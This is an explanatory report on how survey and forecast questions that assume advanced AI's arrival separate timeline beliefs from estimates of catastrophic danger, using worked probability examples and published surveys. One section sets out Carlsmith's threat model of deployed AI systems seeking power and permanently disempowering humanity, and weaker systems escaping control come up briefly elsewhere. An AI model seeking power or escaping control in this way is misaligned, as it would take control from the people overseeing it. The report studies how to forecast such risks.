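# Conditional-on-arrival questions: separating when advanced AI comes from how dangerous it would be

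## What is a conditional-on-arrival question?

A conditional-on-arrival question asks how likely an outcome would be if some advanced form of artificial intelligence existed. The outcome is usually human extinction or another catastrophe on that scale. Several surveys of AI researchers have included such questions, and forecasters with strong track records answered a set of them in 2022. The more familiar estimate, the chance of an AI catastrophe by a given year, combines beliefs about when the technology will come with beliefs about how dangerous it would be.

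Suppose two people, Ruth and Daniel, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%. Ruth gives advanced AI only a 5% chance of arriving by then, but thinks catastrophe is 20% likely if it does. Daniel is 90% confident that it will arrive, but thinks catastrophe is only about 1.1% likely in that case. Multiplying each person's two estimates gives about 1%. Someone who saw only the final figures would consider both of them skeptics and miss that they disagree about how likely advanced AI is to arrive and how dangerous it would be. If a laboratory unveiled a system tomorrow that both accepted as advanced AI, Ruth's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 20%, while Daniel's would stay at about 1%.

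One further question separates them: supposing advanced AI arrives by 2100, how likely is a catastrophe by then? Ruth answers 20% and Daniel 1.1%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts estimated various risks to humanity and debated them in teams. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, found two core disputes in the teams' summaries. One was whether anyone would develop sufficiently advanced AI in time, and the other was whether such an AI would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe. Some forecasters doubted that AI would keep improving with scale and thought it would need new breakthroughs. Some pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little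 reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Either doubt lowers a forecaster's estimate of the risk, so a low median doesn't show which doubt lowered it more.

### The arithmetic

A probability in this setting is a degree of confidence, from 0% (impossible) to 100% (certain). It can't be a frequency, because there are no past arrivals of advanced AI to count.

A fixed-horizon estimate is the probability that something happens by a stated year. Forecasters in the tournament gave three of these for AI extinction risk, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or cuts the population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. A later deadline leaves more time for advanced AI to arrive and for it to do harm, so either could explain the rise.

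A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the usual definition as the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the thing supposed. Ruth puts the chance that advanced AI arrives and catastrophe follows at 1% and the chance that it arrives at 5%, so her probability of catastrophe given arrival is 1% divided by 5%, or 20%. The ratio exists only if the probability of the thing supposed is above zero. Someone who holds that advanced AI cannot possibly arrive by 2100 therefore has no conditional probability in this technical sense, but can still suppose that it arrives and name a figure.

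The law of total probability ties these quantities together. With T for the horizon year and a vertical bar for "supposing that", it reads:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(arrival by T) × P(catastrophe by T | arrival by T) + P(no arrival by T) × P(catastrophe by T | no arrival by T)

The product before the plus sign is the calculation Ruth and Daniel did. The product after it covers the cases in which advanced AI doesn't arrive in time but a catastrophe happens anyway. The example set this second product to zero without saying so. The obvious reason it might be higher is that weaker AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers in 2023 how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such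 as engineered viruses. Such an AI could be far less capable than humans at most things.

How much this last term covers depends on the question's wording. The higher the bar for "advanced", the more kinds of harmful AI count as "no arrival". If the bar is a machine that beats human workers at every task, then one that beats them at nearly every task does not count as arrival, however much damage it does. If the question is about human extinction from any cause, the term also includes nuclear war and pandemics.

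The last term matters most for people who expect AI late. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both add a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from weaker systems if advanced AI does not arrive. Ruth puts 95% on non-arrival, so her total rises from 1% to nearly 1.5%. Daniel puts 10% on it, so his total hardly changes. If an analyst then estimated Ruth's conditional risk by dividing her new total by her 5% chance of arrival, the result would be almost 30%, but her actual answer is 20%. Dividing the total by the chance of arrival gives only an upper bound on conditional risk, which can be well above the true figure for someone with late timelines. Asking the conditional question directly avoids this overestimate.

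### Three ways to word the assumption

The supposition can leave the date of arrival open, set a deadline for it, or fix the time of arrival itself.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, begins one question with "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The question sets no deadline for HLMI or for the harm, so a researcher who expects HLMI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2300 can both answer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the group ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the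 same questions each time, so this open-ended form applies to the whole series.

The same surveys also include an unconditional question about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted this wording to survey an audience at Harvard. The median answer to both questions was 5% in 2023, so a statement that AI researchers put the risk at 5% could be based on either, but only the conditional question assumes that HLMI will exist.

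The 2022 tournament is the standard example of a deadline, but Hadshar notes that the tournament itself had no conditional questions about AI extinction. The organisers put them in a survey that participants took afterwards. It began, "Assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arisen by 2070", and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. AGI in that survey meant cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would. A parallel version assumed transformative AI by 2070, meaning a year in which world GDP exceeds 115% of its highest earlier level.

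The AI Impacts question and the tournament's are easy to confuse because people describe both as "risk given AGI". AI Impacts respondents suppose that the machines will exist eventually and judge the long run, whereas tournament respondents suppose that they will exist by 2070 and judge what happens by a particular year. The two sets of answers could therefore differ because of the dates alone, even if researchers and forecasters agreed about the danger.

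The tournament wording also uses two dates, while the formula above uses one. A forecaster who wanted to rebuild an estimate for 2100 from an answer about AGI by 2070 would also need the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI has *not* arisen by 2070. That includes extinction caused by weaker AI or by AGI that arrives later, for example in 2075.

The narrowest wording fixes when the AI arrives, as in "If AGI arrives in 2035, how likely is catastrophe?" The forecasting site Metaculus comes close to this in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), which has a separate forecast for each period of arrival rather than for single years. The site has shown 50% for arrival between 2025 and 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for 2060 to 2099.

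Answers in this form can be combined with a timeline by multiplying the chance that AGI arrives in each period by the risk if it arrives then. Someone who accepts the Metaculus figures might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the 2030s, 30% in the following two decades, 20% in the rest of the century and 30% of not arriving before 2100. The products for the three arrival periods are 5.6%, 4.8% and 3%, so the total risk from AGI that arrives this century is 13.4%. A full estimate would also add the risk from the case where AGI doesn't arrive before 2100, weighted by its 30% chance.

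Some conditional questions about AI catastrophe depend on a condition other than AI's arrival. On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 27% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurs, an AI failure will have caused it. This question compares AI with other possible causes, so a person could give a high answer while thinking both AGI and catastrophe very unlikely.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

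A single author can use the same method without a survey. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith split one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The premises concern what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they model the effects of gaining power over people reasonably accurately.

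| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and financially feasible | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
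| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The top row is the timeline estimate. Multiplying the other rows gives the conditional risk, which is about 7.9% by 2070 if APS systems are feasible by then. Systems can be feasible without being built, however. If "arrival" also requires strong incentives to build them, the second row becomes part of the condition too, and the figure rises to 9.9%. Carlsmith did not argue for the 65% timeline estimate in the report and encouraged readers with other forecasts to use their own. A reader who thought feasibility by 2070 only 20% likely would arrive at a total risk of 1.6% and look like a skeptic, even if they agreed with Carlsmith's estimates for every later step.

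Carlsmith acknowledged weaknesses in the method. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so assign too little probability to the later ones. Survey respondents told to assume that AGI exists face the same difficulty. Using more premises also tends to lower the product, because people hesitate to give any one premise a very high probability. As a check, Carlsmith redid the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got roughly 5%, but conceded that this was a weak test for someone already used to thinking in terms of the original six. With low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

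The product is also a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For instance, systems that don't meet the APS definition might seek power, a case that falls under the formula's no-arrival term. Carlsmith would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

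In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A change in timelines alone cannot explain the increase. Even with a 100% probability of feasibility, the original chain of premises gives only 7.9%, and adding one or two percentage points for other routes brings the total to at most 9.9%. The probability of at least one later premise, or the allowance for other routes, must have gone up.

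## Is the answer free of timeline beliefs?

Dropping the top row of Carlsmith's table removes his 65% chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070, but the remaining rows still depend on when that happens. Systems that became feasible in 2030 would have forty years to disempower humanity before his deadline, and systems that became feasible in 2069 would have one. Survey questions about AGI have the same problem. A respondent told to assume "AGI by 2070" no longer has to judge whether AGI will arrive by then, but can hardly estimate the danger without some idea of when it arrives, what the world is like then and what the system is like.

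### Averaging over arrival dates

"By 2070" covers every year until then. A respondent who thinks the danger depends on when advanced AI arrives has to average over those years, weighting each by how likely they think it is to arrive then.

Suppose, for simplicity, that AGI will arrive in 2030, in 2065 or not by 2070. Priya and Tomas agree that catastrophe is 20% likely after an arrival in 2030 and 4% likely after one in 2065. Priya gives the two dates probabilities of 60% and 20%, and Tomas gives them 5% and 15%. Once they assume arrival by 2070, Priya's probability for 2030 rises to 75%, so her answer is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 4%, or 16%. Tomas's rises to only 25%, so his answer is 8%. Their answers differ only because they disagree about timelines, but an analyst would conclude that Priya considers AGI twice as dangerous as Tomas does.

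The answer depends on how a person spreads the probability of arrival over the years before the 2070 deadline, not on the total. If Tomas cut his two figures to 1% and 3%, he would still answer 8%. Someone who thinks that current methods will either succeed soon or never might give 3% to 2030 and 1% to 2065, and would then answer 16%, as Priya does.

Real forecasts of the risk vary a lot by arrival date. The Metaculus figures fall from 50% for arrival in the late 2020s to 15% for arrival after 2060, so a person who accepted all of them could answer the "by 2070" question with anything from 15% to 50%. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* gives reasons why the date might matter. If AI doesn't fully automate AI research until 2035, China might have taken the lead from the United States, and today's top companies might have lost theirs to rivals or to a government project.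 Society would also have had a decade to adapt to AI at roughly its present level.

Nick Beckstead's estimates from 2022 are a real example of this averaging. Beckstead, then at a grant-maker called the Future Fund, announced prizes for arguments that changed the fund's views on AI. He put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe through loss of control at 15%, given AGI by 2070. He also gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and 60% by 2100, with the yearly chance falling by about half between 2022 and 2100. If it falls in a straight line, the chance of AGI by 2070 is roughly 41%, nearly half of it before 2043. The 15% is therefore an average with almost equal weight on AGI before 2043 and AGI between 2043 and 2070. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved the 15% to 7% or 35%. If Beckstead thought early AGI much more dangerous than late AGI, an essay purely about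 timelines could have moved the figure part of the way.

Timelines can also shift within months. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint essay by people who had written two opposed forecasts published that April. By the time of the essay, three of the five people who wrote *AI 2027*, the forecast of rapid change, had moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035, and from 2031 to 2033. If someone had asked them a pooled question before and after this shift, their answers could have fallen even if they still thought AGI was just as dangerous.

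The remedy is to ask about each arrival period separately, as Metaculus did. An analyst can then apply one common timeline to everybody's answers, which gives Priya and Tomas the same result. This takes four or five questions instead of one. It also forces people to give figures for periods they consider very unlikely and may not have thought much about. Tomas, for example, would have to say how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in 2030, which he gives a 5% chance.

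### Risk that falls after the horizon

Suppose now that once AGI arrives, whenever that is, the chance of catastrophe is 0.3% a year. The chance of one by 2100 is then about 19% if AGI arrives in 2030, which leaves 70 years, and about 9% if it arrives in 2070, which leaves 30. Two people who both accepted the 0.3% figure would still give different answers if they expected AGI at different times.

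How much this matters depends on how fast the harm would come. If any catastrophe would happen within ten years of arrival, even the 30-year window contains all of the risk. The horizon mostly lowers the answers of people who expect AGI late and think the danger would build slowly, for instance as institutions hand more and more decisions to machines.

A later horizon shrinks the distortion. At the same 0.3% a year, the two probabilities by 2200 are about 40% and 32%, a much smaller proportional gap. The tournament's follow-up survey asked about both 2100 and 2200, and the medians were higher for 2200. But Hadshar points out that there is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are, and adding a century makes this problem worse. The follow-up question also asked about human extinction from any cause, so the later date adds another hundred years of possible wars and pandemics.

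Another option is to count from arrival, as in "within 30 years of AGI's arrival", so that the period covered is equally long for every arrival date. But the answer can't then be used directly in an estimate for 2100, because the window for AGI that arrives in 2090 runs to 2120. To make that estimate, an analyst would also have to ask how the risk is spread over the years after arrival. AI Impacts avoids the cut-off by setting no time limit for its long-run question, but then there is no date by which anyone could check the answer.

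### Arrival as evidence

Someone who expected AGI around 2150 might be asked to suppose that it came by 2035. An error that large suggests that something in their picture of AI was badly wrong. Perhaps AGI didn't need any of the breakthroughs they thought it did, in which case AI might also keep improving quickly after it arrives. Governments and safety researchers would have had far less time to prepare than this person had assumed. The forecasters whose early dates they had dismissed would have been right, which might be a reason to trust those forecasters about the danger too.

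Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They think building strong AGI would require feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. In the Asterisk essay, they accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. So if a survey told them to assume AGI by 2035 and asked about the risk, they could not answer directly from their existing view.

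Should a respondent revise beliefs in this way, or hold them fixed and only move the arrival date forward? Philosophers distinguish two kinds of supposition that give different results here. *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions* (Elstein and Williams, 2014) illustrates them with President Nixon and the nuclear button. If Nixon *had* pressed it, alone in his office in the 1970s, the Soviet Union would have retaliated and devastation would have followed. If he *did* in fact press it, some failsafe must have stopped the launch, since we know there was no nuclear war.

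These are usually called subjunctive supposition (*had* pressed) and indicative supposition (*did* press). In *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson 2021), a person who supposes something indicatively changes their other beliefs as they would on learning it was true. A person who supposes it subjunctively imagines that a "local miracle" made it true and works out what would follow.

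The computer scientist Judea Pearl similarly distinguishes seeing from doing. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the first chapter of his book *Causality*, uses the example of a garden sprinkler that usually runs in the dry season. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season. Pearl represents turning it on by deleting the causal link from season to sprinkler before calculating anything else.

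Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, combine the two distinctions by treating indicative supposition as if the person had observed the event, and subjunctive supposition as if someone had brought it about from outside. In their example, an office worker gives a fire a 0.5% chance and then supposes that the alarm goes off. The chance of a fire rises to 3.2% under the indicative supposition, because fires set off alarms, but stays at 0.5% under the subjunctive one. The chance that people evacuate is 98% under both, because evacuation is an effect of the alarm.

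For AGI, the readings can differ much more than they seem to. Suppose the person who expected AGI in 2150 is torn between two pictures of how AI works, and holds the beliefs in this table.

| Picture of AI | Weight now | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Weight after learning that AGI came by 2035 | Risk of catastrophe after such an arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AGI needs several breakthroughs | 90% | 1% | 15% | 5% |
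| Fast: existing methods are nearly enough | 10% | 50% | 85% | 30% |

On the evidential reading, early arrival is evidence for the fast picture. It raises the person's weight on that picture from 10% to 85%, so the answer is 85% of 30% plus 15% of 5%, or about 26%. On the intervention reading, the two pictures keep their current weights, and the answer is 10% of 30% plus 90% of 5%, or 7.5%. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, call the general version of this second calculation the adjustment formula. It averages the risk under each background condition, using the weights from before the intervention.

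The evidence could also lower the answer. Someone who thought AGI would come early only if it were fairly simple and controllable would find early arrival reassuring. In either direction, the effect is largest for the people who would be most surprised by the arrival. Someone who already expects AGI in the early 2030s learns very little from being told to assume it arrives by 2035.

The survey wordings mostly suggest the evidential reading. "Assume that AGI has arisen by 2070" is in the indicative, and the ratio definition of conditional probability is the standard model of indicative supposition. But as Gebharter and colleagues note, grammar doesn't always settle which reading is meant. Surveys about AGI rarely specify this, although people can follow either reading when they know which one is intended. In the experiments in *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005), participants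 made different predictions depending on whether they believed that someone had merely observed an event or had caused it.

People interpreting the answers can also confuse the readings. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, jokes that investors would rate a person as more likely to be charming if they read the Dynomight blog, although reading it makes nobody charming. A more serious case comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey of AI experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute wrote that comparing the scenarios partially identifies the *additional* risk from rapid progress, which is a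 claim about what rapid progress would cause.

Some of the gap probably is causal. Optimists and pessimists in the survey both argued that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which would be true even if the same technology just arrived earlier. But an expert who has to imagine rapid progress may also infer that AI is easier to build than they thought, and that effect is evidential. The scenarios also differ in more than speed. By 2030, AI is a capable assistant in the slow one and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. The comparison therefore isolates the effect only "partially."

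A survey could ask for the intervention reading directly: "Keep your other beliefs about AI as they are, but suppose that an unexpected discovery brings AGI in 2035." But the answer may depend on what brings AGI. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman raised this kind of objection about obesity. They considered its effect on mortality undefined because it would depend on whether people changed their weight through diet or exercise. Pearl replied on a blog about causal analysis that the effect refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention, whatever the practical method. This makes the mathematics well defined, but a survey respondent still has to work out what the minimal change would be. A lucky discovery in a university and a secret government programme could both bring AGI in 2035, but they would leave very different people in control of it. Kapoor and Narayanan think that strong AGI needs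 slow feedback from the real world, so on their view it isn't obvious that any small change would bring it in 2035.

Under the intervention reading, the arithmetic of the previous section also gives the wrong result. The person in the table gives AGI by 2035 a 5.9% chance overall. Multiplying this by the evidential answer of 26% gives about 1.5%, their probability that AGI comes by 2035 and catastrophe follows. Using the intervention answer of 7.5% instead gives 0.4%, less than a third of the right figure.

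### Different systems under one name

Different definitions of "AGI" can hide a disagreement about timing or create an apparent one. Suppose two people agree that AI able to do most office work will probably come by 2035 and pose little danger. They also agree that AI able to outdo every human expert might follow in the 2060s and would be very dangerous. One of them calls the earlier system AGI, and the other saves the term for the later one. Although their forecasts are the same, the first person will report a short timeline and a low conditional risk, and the second will report a long timeline and a high conditional risk.

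Published definitions of AGI vary. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, described AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. They called the concept "notoriously thorny" and welcomed essays about related concepts, such as transformative AI. Asterisk's essay defines strong AGI as closer to "humans in the cloud", systems that also learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that any notion of AGI describes a system together with its environment, so the same software might count as AGI in one economy and not in another.

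Beckstead defined AGI much as the tournament's follow-up survey did, but also counted any system that causes human extinction or drastically limits humanity's future. Some weaker systems therefore meet the definition only because they cause a catastrophe, which raises the conditional risk most for people with late timelines. If someone gives ordinary AGI by 2070 a 5% chance, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it comes, and gives a further 0.5% chance to a weaker system escaping control and causing a catastrophe, then under the broad definition their chance of AGI is 5.5% and their chance of AGI with a catastrophe is 1%. Their conditional risk is therefore 18%. For someone who gives ordinary AGI an 80% chance but otherwise agrees, the conditional risk rises only from 10% to 10.6%.

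A measurable threshold would give everyone the same condition, and the tournament's GDP threshold for transformative AI is about as measurable as any. But rapid growth is weak evidence of whether the AI could escape human control, and the definition doesn't require AI to have caused the growth. An AI that killed everyone before the economy boomed would never meet the threshold. The choice of condition seems to have affected the forecasts of the tournament's experts. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 6% assuming AGI by 2070 and 3% assuming transformative AI by then.

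Describing the system's abilities in detail is another way to get people to picture the same thing. But it makes the question longer, and a risk estimate for the system described may not apply to the one that arrives. Detailed milestones can also be vague. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an essay on forecasting transformative AI, objected that nobody could tell when people had become "permanently unemployable" rather than just unemployed, and warned that such milestones become less useful as they get closer. The author conceded that the milestones were vague and could be reached at different times, but saw no crisp, verifiable ones that would serve the same purpose.

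### How far the two can come apart

Suppose a survey did all of this at once. It named a single year of arrival, counted the risk from that year and described the system so well that everybody imagined the same one. On the evidential reading, the answer would still contain timeline beliefs. With *k* standing for a picture of how AI works, it is a sum over all the pictures a person considers possible:

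P(catastrophe | arrival) = Σ P(*k* | arrival) × P(catastrophe | *k*, arrival)

The weight on each picture after arrival depends on how likely that picture made arrival, which is a timeline belief. If the chance of AGI by 2035 under the fast picture is lowered from 50% to 5%, arrival becomes weaker evidence for that picture. Its weight then rises only to 36%, and the answer drops from 26% to 14%. This happens even though everything else in the table above stays the same, including the person's starting weights for the two pictures and their views about the danger under each.

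The intervention reading uses P(*k*), the weights from before arrival, so it gives 7.5% in both cases. If the survey has also dealt with averaging, the horizon and the definition, this answer is free of timelines in the strict sense. But multiplying it by a timeline does not give the total risk. The two readings agree only when learning the arrival date would not change a person's estimate of the danger, which is probably true of few people who have thought about AI.

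Even an intervention answer would probably correlate with timelines across people. Anyone who gives more weight to the fast picture in the table will expect AGI sooner and also give a higher risk, because both estimates depend on the same belief about how AI works.

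## What would a skeptic's conditional answer show?

A skeptic may give a low estimate of AI risk because they expect advanced AI to arrive late, because they think it would pose little danger when it did, or because they hold a milder version of both views. If late arrival is the whole reason, asking them to assume arrival should raise their estimate to about the level of people who worry about AI. If low danger is the whole reason, their estimate should hardly change, and if both play a part, it should rise part of the way.

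The table compares three such skeptics with Helen, who is worried. It leaves out catastrophes that happen without AGI.

| | Chance that AGI arrives by 2100 | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 if it does | Total risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Nadia | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Ben | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Marta | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

### Four patterns of answer

Nadia's answer rises from 0.2% to 20%, the same as Helen's. Her low total came from timing, so anyone who wanted to change it would have to argue with her about timelines. She and Helen may still fear different things. Helen may be thinking of AI that seeks power, and Nadia of a war over who controls it. AGI's arrival would also greatly surprise Nadia, and part of her 20% may reflect what she would conclude from having been so wrong. Her answer also doesn't commit her to Helen's policies. Since she gives AGI a 1% chance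 of arriving, she could reasonably want governments to watch for signs of it and put off costly measures until they see some.

Ben's answer only doubles, to 0.4%, so convincing him that AGI is coming soon would barely change his estimate. But his answer could be low for several reasons. He may expect engineers to keep control of AGI, or he may expect any disaster to build up slowly and happen after 2100. He may have pictured something like a better office assistant, in which case he and Helen were answering about different systems. He may also have failed to fully imagine AGI arriving, which Carlsmith warned can happen with a chain of assumptions. And if the question was about extinction, he could give 0.4% and still think AGI likely to kill millions of people.

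Marta's conditional answer is 2%, which is ten times her total but a tenth of Helen's answer. She doubts both that AGI will come and that it would be dangerous. She may firmly believe that the danger is about 2%, or she may think there is a 10% chance that Helen is right about the danger and a 90% chance that there is almost none. In the second case, one very convincing argument could move her to 20%. Group averages are even harder to interpret. If four out of ten skeptics answer 20% and the other six answer 0.4%, the mean is about 8%, although nobody gave an answer close to that.

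The remaining pattern is a higher answer for early dates only. Suppose Dev, another skeptic, answers 20% for AGI that arrives by 2035 and 0.5% for AGI that arrives later. He may be worried about a rushed arrival rather than AGI as such. But AGI that arrives in 2035 also has more time to cause a catastrophe before 2100, and Dev may think that only a dangerous kind of AI could arrive so soon. His answers therefore don't prove that slowing AI down would make it safer. A question conditioned only on arrival by 2100 would also hide this pattern. If Dev thinks that AGI that arrives by 2100 has a 5% chance of arriving by 2035, his answer would average about 1.5%, close to Marta's.

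### An upper bound from two unconditional answers

An analyst can sometimes rule out late arrival as the main explanation without asking the conditional question. A person's total risk has to be at least as large as the part of it that follows arrival:

P(catastrophe) ≥ P(arrival and catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe | arrival)

Dividing by P(arrival) gives an upper bound on the conditional risk:

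P(catastrophe | arrival) ≤ P(catastrophe) / P(arrival)

Ben gives a 0.2% probability of catastrophe by 2100 and a 50% probability that AGI arrives by then. If those probabilities are consistent, his risk conditional on arrival is at most 0.4%, compared with Helen's 20%. Timing can't be the main reason his total risk is so low, because learning only that AGI was certain to arrive by 2100 would at most double it.

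For Nadia, dividing the same 0.2% by 1% gives an upper bound of 20%. Her conditional risk could be as high as Helen's, but it could also be lower. It would be 10% if half of her 0.2% came from weaker AI, and zero if all of it did. The conditional question is therefore much more informative for Nadia than for Ben, whose answer would mainly show whether his numbers are coherent.

All the terms must use the same horizon. Suppose a skeptic says 0.2% for catastrophe by *2050* and 50% for AGI by *2100*. Dividing one by the other gives 0.4% again, but this is not a limit on the conditional risk by 2100, because the 0.2% leaves out catastrophes after 2050. If the skeptic's total by 2100 were 5%, the conditional risk by then could be as high as 10%. The terms must also refer to the same outcome, because a low estimate for extinction doesn't limit someone's estimate for permanent disempowerment.

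The bound follows from the ratio definition of conditional probability, so it applies to the evidential reading of "assume". Someone who takes the intervention reading can give an answer above the bound without contradicting themselves, for instance because they expect AGI by 2100 only if it turns out to be easy to control.

### Splitting a disagreement with logarithms

Timing isn't the main reason for Ben's low estimate, but it is part of the reason. To measure that part, an analyst can compare him with Helen. Her total is 90 times his. Her chance of arrival is 1.8 times his and her conditional risk is 50 times his, and 1.8 × 50 = 90. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

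log(Helen's total / Ben's total) = log(Helen's arrival / Ben's arrival) + log(Helen's danger / Ben's danger)

"Danger" here means the conditional risk. With natural logarithms, the equation is 4.50 = 0.59 + 3.91, so timing accounts for 13% of the gap and danger for 87%.

| Compared with Helen | Timing factor | Danger factor | Share due to timing | Share due to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 90 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
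| Ben | 1.8 | 50 | 13% | 87% |
| Marta | 9 | 10 | 49% | 51% |

If we measure the effect of each disagreement in percentage points, the result depends on the order in which we change them. If Marta adopts Helen's timeline first, her total rises from 0.2% to 1.8%, an increase of 1.6 points. If she adopts Helen's view of the danger first, her total rises to 2%, and adopting Helen's timeline then adds 16 points. The change of timeline multiplies her total by nine in either order, so its contribution on the logarithmic scale is the same.

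The two parts can also cancel, as they do for Ruth and Daniel from the start of the report. Daniel's chance of arrival is 18 times Ruth's, and her conditional risk is 18 times his, so their overall risk estimates are equal and there is no gap to divide.

The method counts only catastrophes that follow arrival, so the analyst first has to subtract any part of a person's total that comes from weaker AI. The method fails when someone answers exactly zero, because zero has no logarithm. The "danger" part, like any conditional answer, may still reflect beliefs about timelines.

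### People who are nearly certain of arrival

The conditional question adds little for people who are almost sure that AGI is coming. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for AI safety leaders surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance was 2033, and the latest was 2045. AGI in this survey meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it.

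The published results give no estimates for AGI by 2100, but someone who considers it as likely as not by 2033 might well say 95%. If that person's total risk is 25%, their conditional risk is at most about 26%. Even if every case without AGI ended in catastrophe, those cases would account for only 5 of the 25 percentage points. The other 20 would have to follow AGI, so the conditional risk is at least 20% divided by 95%, or about 21%. For someone with the same total who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, the conditional risk could be anything from zero to 50%.

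The leaders still disagreed about the risk, with answers from 5% to 95%. Leaving aside catastrophes without AGI, differences in timing explain less than a quarter of that gap on a logarithmic scale. None of the leaders could coherently give AGI less than a 50% chance by 2100, so their probabilities for its arrival differ by at most a factor of two, while the highest risk estimate is 19 times the lowest.

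Some of the rest may come from the wording. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. People who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher risks, but the correlation between date and risk was weak, at −0.25. The summit was about existential risk, so its guests were more likely than other experts to be worried, and probably more likely to expect AGI soon.

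The same arithmetic applies to skeptics. If someone is 95% sure of AGI by 2100 and puts the total risk at 0.2%, their conditional risk is at most 0.21%. An interviewer would learn more by asking why they think AGI would be safe.

### Skeptics who reject the question

Narayanan and Kapoor don't provide the numbers that this arithmetic requires. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they described what they saw as the median outcome and wrote that they had not tried to quantify probabilities. They don't consider themselves AI skeptics, because they expect AI to transform the economy. But they suspect that even the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may be far too high.

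In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that such estimates have neither similar past cases nor a reliable theory to draw on. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from thousands of recorded small ones and well-understood physics. But in their view, past events such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

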